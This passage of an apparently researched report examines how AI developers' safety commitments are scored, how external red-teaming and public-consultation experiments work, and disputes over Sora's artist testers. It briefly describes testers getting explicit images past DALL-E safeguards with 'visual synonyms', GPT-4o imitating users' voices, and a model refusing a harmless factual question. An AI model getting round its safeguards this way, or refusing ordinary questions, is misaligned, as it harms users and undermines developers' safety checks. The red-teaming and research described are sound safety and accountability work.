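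The bar for safety research was lower. OpenAI got the point for its Preparedness Framework, which is a safety framework, not research. Adobe does research on fairness but got nothing, because the scorers did not count fairness as AI safety and no other indicator covered it. This seems harsh, given that the commitment has bias and discrimination in its title and Adobe had done some of what it asks for.

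The scorers were more generous on child safety. They gave Meta the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them, and they doubted that commitments this broad mean much.

These scores are weak evidence that developers kept the promise to share risk research. They show only that twelve companies had done something public in the name of safety. A company could earn the same point by publishing a few harmless papers while withholding its most alarming results.

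The figures on information sharing mostly reflect which organisations a company had joined:

- All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body.
- Nine (56%) got the point for sharing information with other companies.
- Seven (44%) got the point for belonging to a forum that passes on information about risks.
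- Two (12.5%), OpenAI and Anthropic, got the point for sharing information with government. Both had agreed to give the institute access to new models before and after release.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI earned the second and third of these points through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Points earned this way don't show outsiders what the companies told each other. They also complicate one of the paper's main findings, that the forum's six members averaged 74% while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The two points are worth 6.7 percentage points, so membership alone could account for about a fifth of the gap.

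Meta claimed that it had kept the commitment to share information because it had published material on what its models can and cannot do. The researchers disagreed because they read the commitment as covering only information that companies share beyond what they publish. Their reading of the text is fair, and they gave Meta credit for the same material under public reporting. But anyone who cares mainly about what the public learns may prefer Meta's reading.

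### Consultation is missing from the scores

None of the 30 indicators measures whether a company consulted civil society, journalists or creators, so a company could have scored 100% without doing so. The companies had promised to engage with civil society "as appropriate", but the information-sharing indicators cover only sharing with other companies, governments and forums.

External red-teaming comes closest, and eight of the 16 companies got that point. Wang and colleagues also considered two exercises in public input. Anthropic had asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for an AI system, and Meta had invited randomly selected members of the public to discuss the rules for chatbots. Both exercises got zeros under the indicator on helping citizens understand AI, which is reasonable, since asking people for their views does not teach them how the technology works. However,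 the exercises could not count under any other indicator, so they added nothing to either company's score.

The researchers modelled their method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard with 100 indicators that one of them, Rishi Bommasani, had helped create. The index covers what developers disclose about the resources behind a model (such as data and computing power), the model's capabilities and risks, and its distribution and effects in society. It tests openness much more fully than the White House commitments allow. But a developer can disclose a great deal about a finished model without consulting anyone outside the company beforehand.

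### The grades for 2026

The White House scores describe companies as they were at the end of 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses evidence up to 3 June 2026 and includes Chinese and European developers. The institute collected material on 37 indicators in six domains from public documents, safety benchmarks and a questionnaire, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned. Seven experts then graded each company in each domain, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. Three domains relate most directly to the promises to share, withhold and consult.

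| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

Three of the six indicators for risk assessment concern outsiders: independent review of a company's safety evaluations, external testing before deployment, and bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws). OpenAI ranked first in this domain, partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing", although it received the same letter grade as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The indicator on testing before deployment is useful because it takes timing into account, unlike the White House indicator on external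 red-teaming. But it still concerns people who test models, and none of the 37 indicators has a title that refers to civil society, journalists or creators.

The panel was harsher about the promise to withhold unsafe models. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own as danger thresholds approached. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The institute advised Anthropic to reverse the change in the latest version of its safety framework and restore the credibility of its commitments.

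Anthropic nevertheless has the best grade for safety frameworks, a B-. The two judgements are compatible because the grade also covers how well a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, which a framework can do in detail without a firm promise to stop. But the grade alone doesn't show that Anthropic had withdrawn one of its most important pledges, so anyone interested in a particular promise will learn more from the written comments than from the letter grades.

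Some of those comments concern whether an alarming result could stop a release. The institute found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to the decision to deploy a model. It could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without senior executives' agreement. It also urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. These findings are more useful than finding that a document is missing, because they show who could ignore the evidence.

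Some of the ten indicators in the information-sharing grade measure disclosure, such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models and whether it reports serious incidents. Others give credit for participation, such as answering the institute's own questionnaire or endorsing an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence. Endorsing that statement reflects a company's policy views more than its openness about risk.

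Another indicator is whether the company reports under the G7's Hiroshima process, which has a code of conduct for AI developers. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the reporting scheme, in which companies describe their own practices, including consultation. The reports give outsiders claims to check, but they aren't independent evidence that any consultation took place or made a difference.

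### An accord that promised to engage civil society

Technology companies did promise consultation in a separate accord, against deceptive AI content in elections, which they signed at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. The conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* gives the number of signatories as 27. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. The seventh of their eight commitments was to engage with a diverse set of civil society organisations, academics, other experts and governments. The Brennan Center (2024), a policy institute at New York University, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable".

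A year later the same institute checked what the companies had done. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) draws on three occasions when signatories could report their progress. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, and 85% gave him some information. The AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* covered February to September 2024, but fewer than half of the companies contributed. In December, 12 companies answered the Brennan Center's own request. Across the three occasions, the companies addressed about two-thirds of the commitments on average.

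The method was generous to companies that replied. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the assessors accepted the companies' claims as truthful without checking them against outside information, and used each company's best rating from the three occasions. Failing to reply counted against a company, and about 65% of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had sent no report on that occasion. Many of those ratings therefore don't show whether the company kept its promises.

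The Brennan Center (2025) rated at least nine signatories as having met the promise to engage civil society and experts, at least nine as having partly met it and at least six as not having met it. The evidence behind the good ratings varies a lot. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, said it was working with civil society organisations and universities in the US and UK on its rules for prohibited content. That is consultation about a real decision, though the company did not say what these groups had asked for or what changed.

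OpenAI had held round-table discussions with civil society groups about threats to elections. Before deploying a tool for detecting images made by its own generator, it had also invited outside testers, including non-profits and journalists, to apply for access to the tool. This is perhaps the closest example in these scorecards to involving journalists before a release, but the companies' answers do not show that journalists had any say over the image generator itself.

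IBM also met the commitment, because it co-founded a technology ethics laboratory with the University of Notre Dame and belongs to two industry and government bodies. TrueMedia, a non-profit, met it partly by giving journalists and fact-checkers free tools. These activities may well be worthwhile, but the evidence does not show outsiders influencing a product in either case. The commitment lists governments and academics alongside civil society, so a company can satisfy it without consulting anyone who speaks for the people affected.

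Anthropic was rated "partly met". It reported being "in touch" with American civil society organisations to share updates on its election work, but the assessors complained that it gave no detail. By that description, information flowed mainly from the company to the organisations, which would count as informing on Arnstein's ladder of participation, one rung below consultation. TikTok cited an advisory group on elections, but the assessors could not tell from its progress update whether the experts came from inside or outside the company.

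Companies responded differently to the institute's December request, which asked for specific actions, if possible under each numbered commitment. Amazon's reply (Schrantz, 2025) discussed red-teaming and watermarks at some length, and also described how customers could connect securely to the company's cloud services. It listed Amazon's memberships but no consultation with a named civil society group. Arm, which designs computer chips, sent one paragraph. ElevenLabs replied the same day with a link to an earlier update. Google referred the institute to its existing report on the election accord, then gave detailed, numbered answers about the White House commitments.

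No civil society group was a party to the accord, and the signatories gave no one a way to audit them. The Brennan Center recommends that companies in any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits, overseen by a board of experts from universities and civil society. It also wants civil society groups to help write the commitments. The groups could then insist that a donation or a membership not count as engagement.

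### How much weight the scores deserve

Two teams can score the same act differently. OpenAI and Microsoft set up a $2 million fund to improve voters' understanding of AI. The Brennan Center counted it towards OpenAI's commitment to educate the public, which it rated as met. Wang and colleagues scored OpenAI zero on helping citizens understand the technology, because the company had said the fund would improve knowledge of AI's capabilities but had not mentioned its nature, limitations or impact. A score depends heavily on how the scorers define the promise, and they have to decide more for themselves when the promise is vague.

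Critics can also object that scorecards reward paperwork. A company with a large policy department can publish a document for every indicator, while a smaller one that takes more care but writes less gets zeros. This objection largely holds for the White House scores. Wang and colleagues argue that relying on companies' own disclosures is fair because each company controls its score. A company that has done the work can usually correct a zero with little effort, and Anthropic already has a web page that lists what it has done on each of its commitments. The researchers recommend that signatories to future commitments publish a similar report, perhaps six months after signing.

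The scorers also scrutinise what companies write. Salesforce claimed credit for a programme that pays people to find security flaws, but Wang and colleagues refused the point because the company had not said that the programme covered its AI systems. The Future of Life Institute considers companies' conduct as well as their documents. It judged Meta's written policy on whistleblowers to be reasonable, but said that Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stops a person from criticising the company. These checks work best when a company's claim is visibly incomplete or its conduct is already public, and they would not catch a well-written false statement about something that happened in private.

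Some of the graders are also advocates. The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and its panel includes the president of Encode, which advocates AI regulation. The Brennan Center also wants enforceable rules, and a poor result for voluntary promises supports its case. Bommasani has been involved in the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act, though according to the paper, its work was unrelated.

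A grader's commitment to a cause doesn't make its grades wrong, but it does make it more important to show how they were reached. Wang and colleagues published a justification and any sources for each of their 480 scores, so readers can dispute individual scores. The Brennan Center published the companies' answers alongside its ratings. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence but keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot see whether one severe or lenient reviewer moved the average.

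Graders with different methods and aims agree to some extent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the three highest scores in both the White House study and the 2026 index, with Meta some way behind. In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their progress. Wang and colleagues summarise the six replies as showing more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of information sharing or public reporting. This agreement makes it less likely that the broad pattern comes from one team's prejudices, but it is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because all three assessments relied heavily on what the companies chose to say.

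Scorecards may still be useful to people who want to put pressure on a company. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's 2024 study of an older index that ranks technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. Kogen reviewed internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others, and concluded that the index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information. It is easier to show that an index helps campaigners than that it changes what companies do.

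A scorer could fairly easily add an indicator for consultation. A yes-or-no question would invite the paperwork that critics complain about, so it would be better to require dated answers to the six questions for judging a consultation, with the names of the groups involved. A company could still invent or embellish its answers, but the groups it named could object.

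## Outsiders in risk research: red-teaming, public-input experiments and surveys

A developer can earn credit in a scorecard for using outside testers without anyone learning what the testers saw or what came of their work. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes in some detail how OpenAI has run external red-teaming since the launch of DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022.

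### How external red-teaming works

OpenAI's own staff first choose which areas to test, based on early results and the abilities they expect to improve. Ideally, they also write down who might cause harm in each area, to whom and how. The priorities for GPT-4 included the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and signs that the model might act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3 they were misleading images and bias in how the model depicted people. The staff then recruit testers suited to the chosen areas, who may be specialists in attacking AI systems, experts in a field such as law or medicine, academic groups, or firms that sell red-teaming.

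This order of work is sensible, but it means that outsiders mostly answer the company's questions. Ahmad and colleagues write that testers, once they arrive, help to narrow or broaden the areas. Testers can do this most easily in an open-ended exercise, where OpenAI lets them explore the model as they like. In a more structured exercise, the company may specify the dangers in advance and tell testers how to present their findings, which leaves them less room to pursue other dangers.

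What testers can discover also depends on which version of the model they get. The paper compares four.

| Version | What testers can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | The model's underlying dangers, early enough to influence the first rounds of further training | How the finished product will behave; the model is also harder to use |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model itself refuses harmful requests | How safe the finished product will be |
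| Before release, with safeguards on the model and the system around it | Whether some of the outer safeguards hold | How the company detects and deals with users who break its rules |
| After release | How the whole product behaves in ordinary use | The chance to find a fault before the public does |

People who test the earliest version of a model have the best chance of affecting how OpenAI trains it, but the company may then change the model so much that their findings no longer apply. Those who test a nearly finished version can describe it accurately, but by then the company is unlikely to rebuild it.

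Ahmad and colleagues do not set a minimum testing period or specify what testers may publish about their work. They warn that a newly discovered jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) could help people misuse the model, and they recommend strict control of such information and responsible disclosure. These recommendations leave open whether testers can talk about a flaw once the company has fixed it.

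They recommend "fair compensation", informed consent and mental-health support, because testers spend their time with disturbing material. They also point out that red-teamers see new models before their competitors in research or business do, which may give the testers an unfair advantage. A tester who values that advantage has some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Each tester usually records the prompt, the model's answer, the type of harm and how serious it seems. OpenAI's staff then decide whether an existing policy covers the answer and whether the answer breaks it. If no policy applies, they consider writing one or changing how they want the model to behave. They also turn some of the testers' prompts into automated tests, which they can easily repeat on later models. For DALL-E 3, they had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the red-teamers'. They used the larger set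 to check whether the language model that passes requests to the image generator refused or rewrote prohibited ones.

The developer writes the system card at the end of this process. According to Ahmad and colleagues, developers "might choose to disclose" which versions people tested and when, the testers' backgrounds, and some examples that influenced decisions. OpenAI has disclosed such details in several system cards. But nothing guarantees that a card will mention a tester's warning that the company considered and rejected, and if the card omits it, readers would not know the warning existed.

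Red-teaming has been fairly effective at getting developers to act on individual faults. Testers of GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation, found that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI used their data to develop safeguards and a test that detects when the model departs from its approved voices. Testers of the DALL-E systems got sexually explicit pictures by using "visual synonyms", which describe something innocent that looks like the forbidden thing, and OpenAI strengthened its defences before deployment. OpenAI is the only source for both accounts.

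The paper gives no example of red-teamers stopping a release. Ahmad and colleagues seem aware of this gap. They write that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and some accountability for the risks it uncovers, and that developers need to do more to include the public's views in decisions about how models behave.

### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public write the principles used to train a chatbot. The experiment used Constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write a list of principles (the "constitution") and train the model to prefer answers that fit them. A typical principle begins "Choose the response that..."

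The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools did not cover it. They also excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on proposed rules for a chatbot on a website called Polis, and could propose their own rules after voting on about 30. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

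Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant proposals, which left 275 statements. They removed some proposals because training could not achieve them, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which the model had no means of doing.

To choose among the rest, the researchers did not simply count votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and each statement got a score for "group-aware consensus":

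share agreeing in the first group × share agreeing in the second group.

Suppose 95% of one group and 40% of the other support a statement. If the groups are the same size, about two-thirds of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The cut-off was 0.723, so even a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other (0.72) would narrowly have failed. The researchers set the cut-off there to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution that Anthropic was using for Claude.

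The paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the experiment a welcome step towards more democratic methods but cautions that it is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula weakens that objection by requiring a statement to be popular in both groups, but a small minority within either group could still lose every vote.

About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on being easy to understand, including for people with disabilities. More than half of the public's principles promoted good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's focused more on preventing bad behaviour.

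The researchers then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds. The two models were about equally capable. On a broad test of knowledge and language, the public model answered 72.3% of questions correctly and the standard model 72.4%. On school mathematics, the public model scored 85.6% and the standard model 85.2%. On a test for social stereotypes, the public model was less biased than the standard model in all nine categories, and the difference was comparatively large for disability.

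Human raters also chatted with both models and chose the answers they preferred. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, the kind used to rank chess players. The models did not differ significantly on helpfulness. The standard model scored 22 points higher on a measure called harmlessness in the paper's text but "harmfulness" in its results table, so it is unclear which model the raters found safer. The difference is small either way, since under the usual Elo formula a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons.

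On a test of political opinions, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less like those of Americans in every part of the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, which would fit the public's wish for impartiality. People may well want a chatbot that doesn't share their politics, so a model can follow their wishes and still answer less like them.

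The public model was more willing to answer when the evidence was clear. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

Only the constitutions differed, so this is good evidence that changing the principles changes the model. It is weaker evidence for the value of public participation, because Anthropic's staff might have reduced bias just as much by writing principles about accessibility themselves. Huang and colleagues also had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on evaluating such constitutions, observed that nobody had yet investigated how far a model follows a specific principle. Participants did not decide what the model should do when two principles conflict, and the researchers left that to the model.

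The participants had a slight effect on a released product. In its model card for Claude 3 (2024), Anthropic reported that it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. Most consultations lack such a traceable change. Anthropic still kept considerable control, because it chose which of the public's principles to adopt.

### OpenAI's collective alignment work

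OpenAI consulted the public about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), the company mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported results from about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could write in their own language.

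Participants saw between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They differed from it mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

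If OpenAI calculated the 80% figure by comparing answers two at a time, as it did in a follow-up study, random rankings would agree about half of the time. The figure also measures agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec, which OpenAI admits is open to interpretation. OpenAI adds that the model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement could therefore come from that training and not from anything in the Model Spec.

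OpenAI looked for possible amendments in two ways. In the first, a model searched for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model then checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But the researcher's method would be hard to use with many more people.

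OpenAI staff then weighed all the proposals against the company's safety policy, its product plans and dangers that the participants had not considered. OpenAI distinguishes clarifications of existing principles from changes to the principles themselves. It also warned that it was less likely to accept changes to the rules at the top of the Model Spec's hierarchy.

The outcomes follow that distinction fairly closely. One accepted change concerned political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of OpenAI's announcement, reproduces the text before and after. The old version allowed "general persuasive political content". The new one allows content written for "an unspecified or broad audience", on any topic, politician or party. Both versions forbid content that exploits the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them. The difference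 is likely to be small for most users.

OpenAI did not adopt the participants' bolder requests. Many wanted the models to write political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI refused because of the danger of targeting individuals on a large scale. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* forbids individualised campaign messages, even if a person reviews them before they go out. Many participants also supported erotica for consenting adults. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), another secondary account, reports that OpenAI deferred this until it had done more research and product development.

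OpenAI gave reasons for these refusals. A careful company might reasonably overrule the participants, who had judged each answer separately and did not have to weigh, for example, erotica against the protection of children or tailored messages against mass manipulation. The refusals therefore do not prove that the exercise was a sham. However, OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the replies and made the decision, and it did not go back to the participants to ask whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

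In January 2026 OpenAI published a more detailed dataset from the same participants. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the participants' comments into criteria for judging the answers to 986 prompts. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, the criteria include citing evidence from real trials and not implying that poorer people are lazy. One version of the data keeps the conflicting opinions, while another keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt. The researchers acknowledge that the second version often reflects the dominant views.

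The researchers tested whether these criteria matched people's preferences, using new answers to 140 of the prompts. They recruited 982 people, of whom 685 had taken part in the original study. The criteria predicted individual preferences poorly. When they favoured one of two answers, a participant chose that answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were a better but still rough guide to the group's preferences, matching the participants' combined ranking on about 75% of pairs.

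Publishing the criteria lets outsiders compare later models with what the participants asked for, which is rarely possible. A university could score a new OpenAI model against the criteria to find out whether it had moved closer to what the participants wanted. Such a change would not prove that the participants caused it, but scoring the model is better than relying on the company's own summary. Hitzig and colleagues add that the criteria represent the participants' views and not OpenAI's, so the company has made no promise to follow them.

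### Anthropic's interviews with 81,000 users

Anthropic has consulted far more people, though about much broader questions. Over one week in December 2025 it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. A version of Claude asked each person a fixed set of questions about what they wanted from AI and what they feared, then follow-up questions based on their answers. Claude also sorted the replies into categories, and a small team of researchers analysed them with names and other identifying details removed. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reported the results in March 2026.

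The largest group, 19%, mainly wanted help to do their jobs better. Others wanted personal growth (14%), help with organising their lives (14%) or more free time (11%). When the interviewer asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards what they wanted, 81% said yes.

Their worries were more varied. About 27% mentioned unreliable answers, 22% the effects on jobs, and 22% the loss of human control over decisions. About 15% worried about inadequate laws and oversight, and 7% about AI escaping human control or causing human extinction. These figures overlap because most people raised more than one concern. Concern about jobs and the economy was the best predictor of how people felt about AI overall.

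Of the respondents who said unreliability led to bad decisions, 79% had encountered the problem themselves, while fears of losing work to AI were much more often about the future. This matters for risk research because users can report faults they have seen, but their predictions about the economy are not obviously better than anyone else's.

Anthropic acknowledges that the respondents were all active Claude users who had found the product useful enough to keep using. The interviewer also asked about their hopes first, which may have made their replies more positive. Anthropic at first wrote that 67% of people around the world viewed AI positively, and the next day corrected this to 67% of interviewees. People who refuse to use AI, or who tried Claude and gave up, were largely absent. Many people affected by AI without choosing it were also absent, such as illustrators whose clients now use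 image generators. Only 4% of respondents raised intellectual property and data rights, but a survey of artists might well give a very different figure.

The survey also collected views on AI without consulting people on a decision. Nobody asked the participants whether Anthropic should release a particular model or what safeguards it should have. Their wishes would have been hard to apply anyway, because 12% complained that AI is too restricted and 11% that it is too agreeable and doesn't challenge people enough. A developer could cite the survey to support either loosening or tightening a model's limits.

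Anthropic writes that the interviews inform how it builds Claude, but it does not identify any resulting change to a model. Most of the follow-up it describes is more research, including a study of how Claude affects users' wellbeing over time. It also planned to work with its partners in science and the non-profit sector to find out where Claude needs to improve. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a monthly survey about the economy that uses the same interviewing tool. Another Anthropic survey found broad agreement among Americans, across party lines, that the companies building AI should be accountable.

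Anthropic's experiment with 1,002 people and OpenAI's study of about the same size had documented effects on Claude's principles and OpenAI's Model Spec, respectively. The much larger set of interviews, with 80,508 people, has no such documented effect so far. This is probably because participants in the two smaller studies were asked for proposals or judgements that the company could turn into a rule, while those interviewed were asked about their lives. The interviews may still have influenced staff in ways that nobody wrote down.

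### Research without an invitation

All of these participants answered questions that a developer had chosen. Academics and journalists can choose their own, and once a model is public they can test the product people use. They can also keep testing it as the developer changes it. Ahmad and colleagues admit that findings from red-teaming before release go out of date, and continued testing compensates for this. However, independent researchers usually find faults only after the public has started using the model.

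Researchers who test a chatbot without the company's invitation may violate its terms of use, because they have to ask the chatbot to help a stalker or give voters false information to find out whether it will. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that this discourages honest research, because people fear that the company will suspend their accounts or take legal action. They considered developers' own researcher access programmes an inadequate substitute for independent access, because the programmes had too little funding, represented too few communities and were not independent of the company's interests.

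Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would commit them not to take legal action against people who do safety research in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect the same people from losing their accounts. Each is of limited use without the other, since a researcher who is safe from lawsuits still cannot do much if the company locks her out.

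Criminals could also claim to be doing research, so a developer can't be expected to tolerate every attempt to get instructions for a weapon just because the user claims a university connection. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies could let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, decide who qualifies, or could set up a fair way to appeal against suspensions. The first option would also keep a company from refusing access to a researcher merely because her last article embarrassed it.

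Protection from lawsuits doesn't ensure that anyone will act on a report. Longpre and a larger group of experts in software security, law and other fields addressed this in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They wanted researchers to report flaws in a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. They wanted developers to run programmes, borrowing from software companies' bug bounties, that accept reports about a broad range of flaws and protect the people who submit them. They also called for a system to pass reports on to everyone affected, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model will often work on others.

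Developers' low White House scores for rewarding outsiders who report flaws suggest that they had made little progress on such programmes by the end of 2024. A bounty can also be too narrow to help most academics and journalists. If it pays only for security holes, someone who discovers that a chatbot treats women's medical complaints as less serious than men's may have nowhere to report it and no promise of protection.

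Developers have been more open with the data from their own consultations. Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes and statements from the constitution experiment, and OpenAI released its participants' rankings and comments. Outsiders can use this data to check how a company interpreted the public's answers, but they can learn little from it about how the company's models fail.

Uninvited researchers are well placed to show what changed because of their work, if they can publish it. A dated report of a flaw, with the prompts that produced it, lets anyone repeat the test after the company announces a repair. An invited red-teamer may have found the same flaw months earlier, but the public often has to rely on the developer's account of what happened next.

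## Creators, journalists and advocacy groups consulted before a product's release: case reports

Creators and advocacy groups who comment on an unreleased product seldom leave data that others can analyse. The public learns about their role from the developer's announcements or, when something has gone wrong, from participants and journalists. The known cases are therefore a skewed sample, since a few testers who leak a product attract more news coverage than several hundred satisfied ones. If a charity privately persuades a developer to drop a bad feature, the public may never find out, because the feature is never released and neither side has much reason to mention it.

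Case reports can show in some detail how consultation succeeds or fails, but not how often it works. The most detailed ones are about OpenAI, so they are a poor guide to what Google or Meta does.

### Sora and its artists

When OpenAI announced its video generator Sora in February 2024, it gave red-teamers access to look for harms. It separately gave access to "a number of visual artists, designers, and filmmakers", who it said would help make the model as useful as possible to creative professionals.

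OpenAI said in Sora's system card that hundreds of artists from more than 60 countries had given feedback by the time of the release. Digital Trends reported that about 300 had access in late November. The artists could use a working model rather than just watch a demonstration, and some of them liked it. In March 2024 OpenAI published a selection of their comments, including one from the director Paul Trillo, who praised Sora for "bringing to life new and impossible ideas".

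On 26 November 2024, a group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's video tool, opened their access to the public on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and posted an open letter to "corporate AI overlords" (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*). According to Digital Trends, they had used their login credentials to build a page where anyone could generate clips. The page worked for about three hours. OpenAI then temporarily shut off early access for every artist in the programme, according to a note at the top of the letter, PR Puppets' *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*.

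The group wrote that OpenAI had promised to treat them as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners", but they believed it was luring them into "art washing", by which they meant telling the world that artists find Sora useful. They complained that hundreds of people were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion, while a few would have their films screened after winning a competition. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve each clip before a tester could publish it.

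OpenAI rejected the accusations, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). The company said that taking part was voluntary and that testers did not have to give feedback or even use the tool. It said they only had to use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details during development. It added that hundreds of artists had helped it decide which features and safeguards to prioritise.

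These two accounts are largely compatible, since people can volunteer for something and still resent doing it unpaid. The approval rule matters more for judging the consultation. If the protesters described it correctly, the public saw only the testers' videos that OpenAI had approved, and testers needed the company's permission to demonstrate a fault publicly.

The letter isn't a reliable measure of what the testers thought, though. More than 600 artists signed it, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI's Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024). If only about 300 had access, at least half of the signatories came from outside the programme. The testers who leaked Sora also wrote that they had nothing against AI as an artistic tool, and that OpenAI would probably not have invited them otherwise. If that is right, the artists with the strongest objections to Sora never got to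 test it.

The clearest change that OpenAI has attributed to artists, described in the system card, was letting paying users download videos without a visible watermark. The protest had no visible effect on the product. OpenAI released Sora on 9 December, 13 days after the leak. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024), OpenAI let only a small set of invited testers make videos of real people. The company said in *Sora is here* that it would widen access to this feature as it improved its defences against deepfakes. It also kept the product from people under 18 and from users in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Some of these limits may suit artists, but OpenAI did not attribute them to artists' advice.

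### Sora 2: objections after the launch

OpenAI launched a second version of Sora, which also generates sound, on 30 September 2025. The company had foreseen the main dispute that followed. *Sora 2*, a web version of the system card, mentions "unauthorized use of likeness" as a problem that depends heavily on context. The *Sora 2 System Card* describes how OpenAI worked with internal red-teamers to identify new challenges and choose safeguards. The company began with a limited number of invited users, blocked all video uploads, and restricted uploads of images showing a realistic person.

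OpenAI also planned to bring back the watermark, putting a visible, moving mark on videos that people downloaded from the Sora app or website, along with hidden data about their origin. This partly reversed its concession to the artists of 2024. OpenAI had consulted far more filmmakers, who want a clean picture, than people whose faces appear in fakes, who want viewers to know that the videos are fake.

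Despite the safeguards, some users made videos that imitated the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. In October 2025 OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston and the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, expressing regret and announcing stronger safeguards for voices and likenesses. Owners of film and television characters also objected, because OpenAI had at first expected them to opt out if they didn't want their characters in Sora videos. Within days of the launch Altman promised them more detailed control over the use of those characters.

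These objections influenced OpenAI more visibly than the 2024 protest letter had, probably in large part because the objectors had more power. Cranston was famous and had a union's support, and film studios can sue. The artists who leaked Sora could only embarrass the company, and only for about three hours. But Cranston and the studios got their changes after the launch, when people had already made the videos, so OpenAI was fixing a problem rather than consulting them before release.

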